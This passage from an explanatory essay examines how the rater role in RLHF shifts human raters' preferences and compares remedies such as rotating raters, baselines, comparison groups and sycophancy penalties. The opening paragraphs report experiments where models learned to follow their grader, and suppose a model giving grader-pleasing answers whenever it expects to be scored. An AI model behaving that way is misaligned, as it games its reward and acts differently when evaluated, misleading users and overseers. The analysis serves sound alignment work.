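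These experiments used deliberately false beliefs and mostly coding tasks, and the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. The grader was a computer program, not a person. But Højmark and colleagues' definition of a grader includes reward models, which companies train on human ratings. A model could plausibly learn to follow the preferences that people express only while rating, though no one has yet shown this.

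A shift in raters' preferences could therefore matter even if it ended when they stopped rating. Suppose that, on some scale of bluntness, the role leads raters to reward 54, but they prefer 50 in the chatbots they use at home. A model that serves users might settle on 50 where it could distinguish the two preferences. A model that follows its grader would produce 54 whenever it predicted that its answer would be scored, and training would reinforce this because 54 scores higher. More ratings from the same raters would not reveal the mistake, since they would all reward it.

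### What a company could do about it

The figures below use the invented chatbot example to show what different remedies would achieve, again assuming a pull of 0.5 and a push of 4.

| Remedy | Where the chatbot settles |
|---|---|
| None | 58 |
| Train on the ratings from all earlier rounds as well as the latest | 58, but more slowly |
| Replace half of the raters with new ones each round | 55.3 |
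| Replace all of the raters each round | 54 |
| Take half of each round's answers from people whom neither the role nor the chatbot has affected | 52.7 |
| Measure the push from the role and subtract it each round | 50 |

Keeping old ratings is attractive because it takes little effort. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found that pooling ratings from every round worked much better than using only the latest. However, the study used a large reward model with fixed preferences in place of human raters, so the old ratings never went out of date. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proved that using data from earlier rounds lets retraining converge in more cases. That helps with a chatbot that never settles, but the blunt chatbot already settles in the wrong place.

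Rotating raters limits their exposure, but the role still affects them because new raters also know that an AI will learn from them. The company would also keep replacing experienced raters who have noticed the missing doses with people who haven't. New raters may also have used the chatbot at home. If they have done so for a year, it has already influenced their answers, and the real result will be closer to 58 than to 54.

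A baseline measure is a set of choices raters make before they start. It should include choices they make for their own use, without any mention of training. In the example, it would record the original 50, which the company can't recover from later ratings. But a baseline can't show what caused a later change, so the company also needs a comparison group of similar people who never take the job.

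The company has to decide whether people in the comparison group may use the chatbot. When the chatbot is at 58, raters answer 58, and people in the comparison group who use it just as much answer 54. The 4-point difference isolates the effect of being a rater. But using the chatbot has also moved the comparison group from 50 to 54, so a company that treated that group's answers as the public's original preference would be 4 points too high. Only people who had neither rated nor used the chatbot would still answer 50, and they may be hard to find and unlike the people the chatbot is for.

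Still, in this example the company can undo the shift if it knows the size of the push. If it subtracts 4 points from its raters' answers every round, the chatbot moves from 58 to 54, then 52, then 51, and returns to 50. This works because the raters still feel some pull toward their old preference. But the correction would also remove anything useful they had learned, so the company should first find out how much of the difference informed newcomers would accept.

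Fixed reference data carry a similar risk. Answers collected from unaffected people in 2026 can keep a chatbot from drifting, but by 2030 they may tie it to views that the public has abandoned for good reasons. The company should therefore collect new answers from new people every year or so. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends periodic audits and *calibration tasks*, which are items with agreed answers, to keep labels from drifting. Those agreed answers need the same regular updating. A rater who departs from one may have become careless or may have spotted an error in it. Hidden repeats can show that her answers have changed but not why, so somebody has to ask her.

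Shapira and colleagues instead correct the training itself. They add a penalty for agreeing with the user, just large enough to keep training from making the chatbot more sycophantic. This method needs no new raters, but it works only for problems that engineers have already identified. They would not have thought to penalize bluntness, for example, in a chatbot whose raters kept asking for more of it.

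Following up with raters comes too late to correct the model they helped train, but it can guide the next one. Six months after the job ends, the company could have former raters and the comparison group choose replies for their own use. If the two groups again prefer the same kinds of replies, the raters' shift depended on the role or on recent exposure, and the company has little reason to build it into a product for people who have never had the job. If the former raters still differ, the company can ask whether informed newcomers agree with them.
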